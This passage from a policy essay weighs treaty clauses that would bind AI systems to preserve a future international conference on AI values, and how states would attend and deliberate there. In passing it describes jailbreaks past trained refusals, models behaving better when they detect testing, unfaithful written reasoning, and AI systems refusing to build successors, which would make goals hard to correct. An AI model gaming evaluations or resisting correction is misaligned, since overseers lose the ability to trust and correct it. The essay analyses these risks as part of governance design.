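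Patell and Guest suggest writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the specifications of American AI systems. They think this could work as a signal of good intentions but doubt that it could yet serve as a guarantee. Their reasons apply equally to a promise to preserve a conference:

- Reliability: users regularly get AI systems to do things that their developers trained them to refuse.
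- Verification: other states would have to confirm that the known systems contain the promise and that nobody has since removed it. They would also need to know that there are no secret systems, which might require tracking most of the computing power in the leading country.
- Dual use: a system could help design an ordinary rocket or factory, and people could then use it for a banned step without the system's help.
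- Successors: a system that keeps the promise might help to build one that does not.

*Treaty-Following AI* adds that some models behave better when they recognise that they are being tested, and that a model's written reasoning may not show how it reached its answer. An agent might therefore pass every inspection and still fail in actual use. Scher and colleagues also warn that time may be short and that some developments in AI would make reliable monitoring impossible.

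Patell and Guest suggest that each AI system could refuse to help build its successor unless the successor contains the same promise. They acknowledge that this is dangerous, because developers rely on being able to change a system's goals when they discover a mistake, and anyone who could make a promise permanent could do the same with a bad principle. A promise meant to keep values open could itself become a form of lock-in. It would be safer if the promise ended when the conference decided, but then the systems would need a reliable signal that a real conference had decided, and whoever controlled that signal could release them from the promise early.

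Such a clause would also force states to settle some value questions now. Someone has to tell the AI systems what counts as foreclosing a choice, including whether a government that uses AI to persuade other countries to cancel the conference is foreclosing the question or taking part in ordinary politics. The preference for caution in *SIGMA* is also a moral position. A person who thinks that each year of delay causes many deaths, or leaves many digital beings without protection, could reasonably reject it. States can postpone the question of votes for AI systems, but they have to choose an arrangement for the meantime, and with today's values they will probably choose the one that leaves humans in charge.

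A narrow promise would still have some value. With a list of banned steps and an end date, it would involve far fewer value judgements than a full alignment target, and states with very different moral views could accept it. It would work best as one protection among several, because even an imperfect refusal would make a secret breach harder to organise. It could not yet replace the limit on training or the chips held abroad.

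### Meeting, deliberating and acting on the result

A clause can influence attendance more than any other aspect of the deliberation. The model clause names a convener, sets a latest date and bars states from withdrawing before the conference, so a state that stayed away would clearly break its promise. A court could do little more than declare the breach, and only if the treaty gave it jurisdiction. But powerful states give up almost nothing by attending, so most of them would probably come.

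Sincere deliberation is much harder to require. States are legally expected to be willing to change their positions, but a government can send delegates to listen politely for a month with no intention of changing its own. Drafters could still make pretence more difficult by requiring governments to publish their positions and reasons six months ahead, disclose which AI systems advised their delegations, and give every delegation equally capable advisers. They could also require public assemblies in each country before the conference, so that delegates had to answer to people outside their own ministries. These measures would not guarantee open minds, but they would give less powerful states and their citizens a fairer chance to work out their own views, which they may not get if all the explanations come from one country's AI systems.

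Paragraph 3 makes the result legally binding, but in the bargaining example B's legal right to 42 was worth little once A's strength reached 0.95. Whether the strongest party acts on a decision it dislikes will depend on how much its power has grown, what it still needs from the others, and whether its own AI systems would help it refuse. These factors will mostly be settled before the conference starts. States that want the decision carried out would have to get the training limit, the chips abroad and the tested refusals into the original treaty, because the leading power will have less reason to agree to them as its lead grows.
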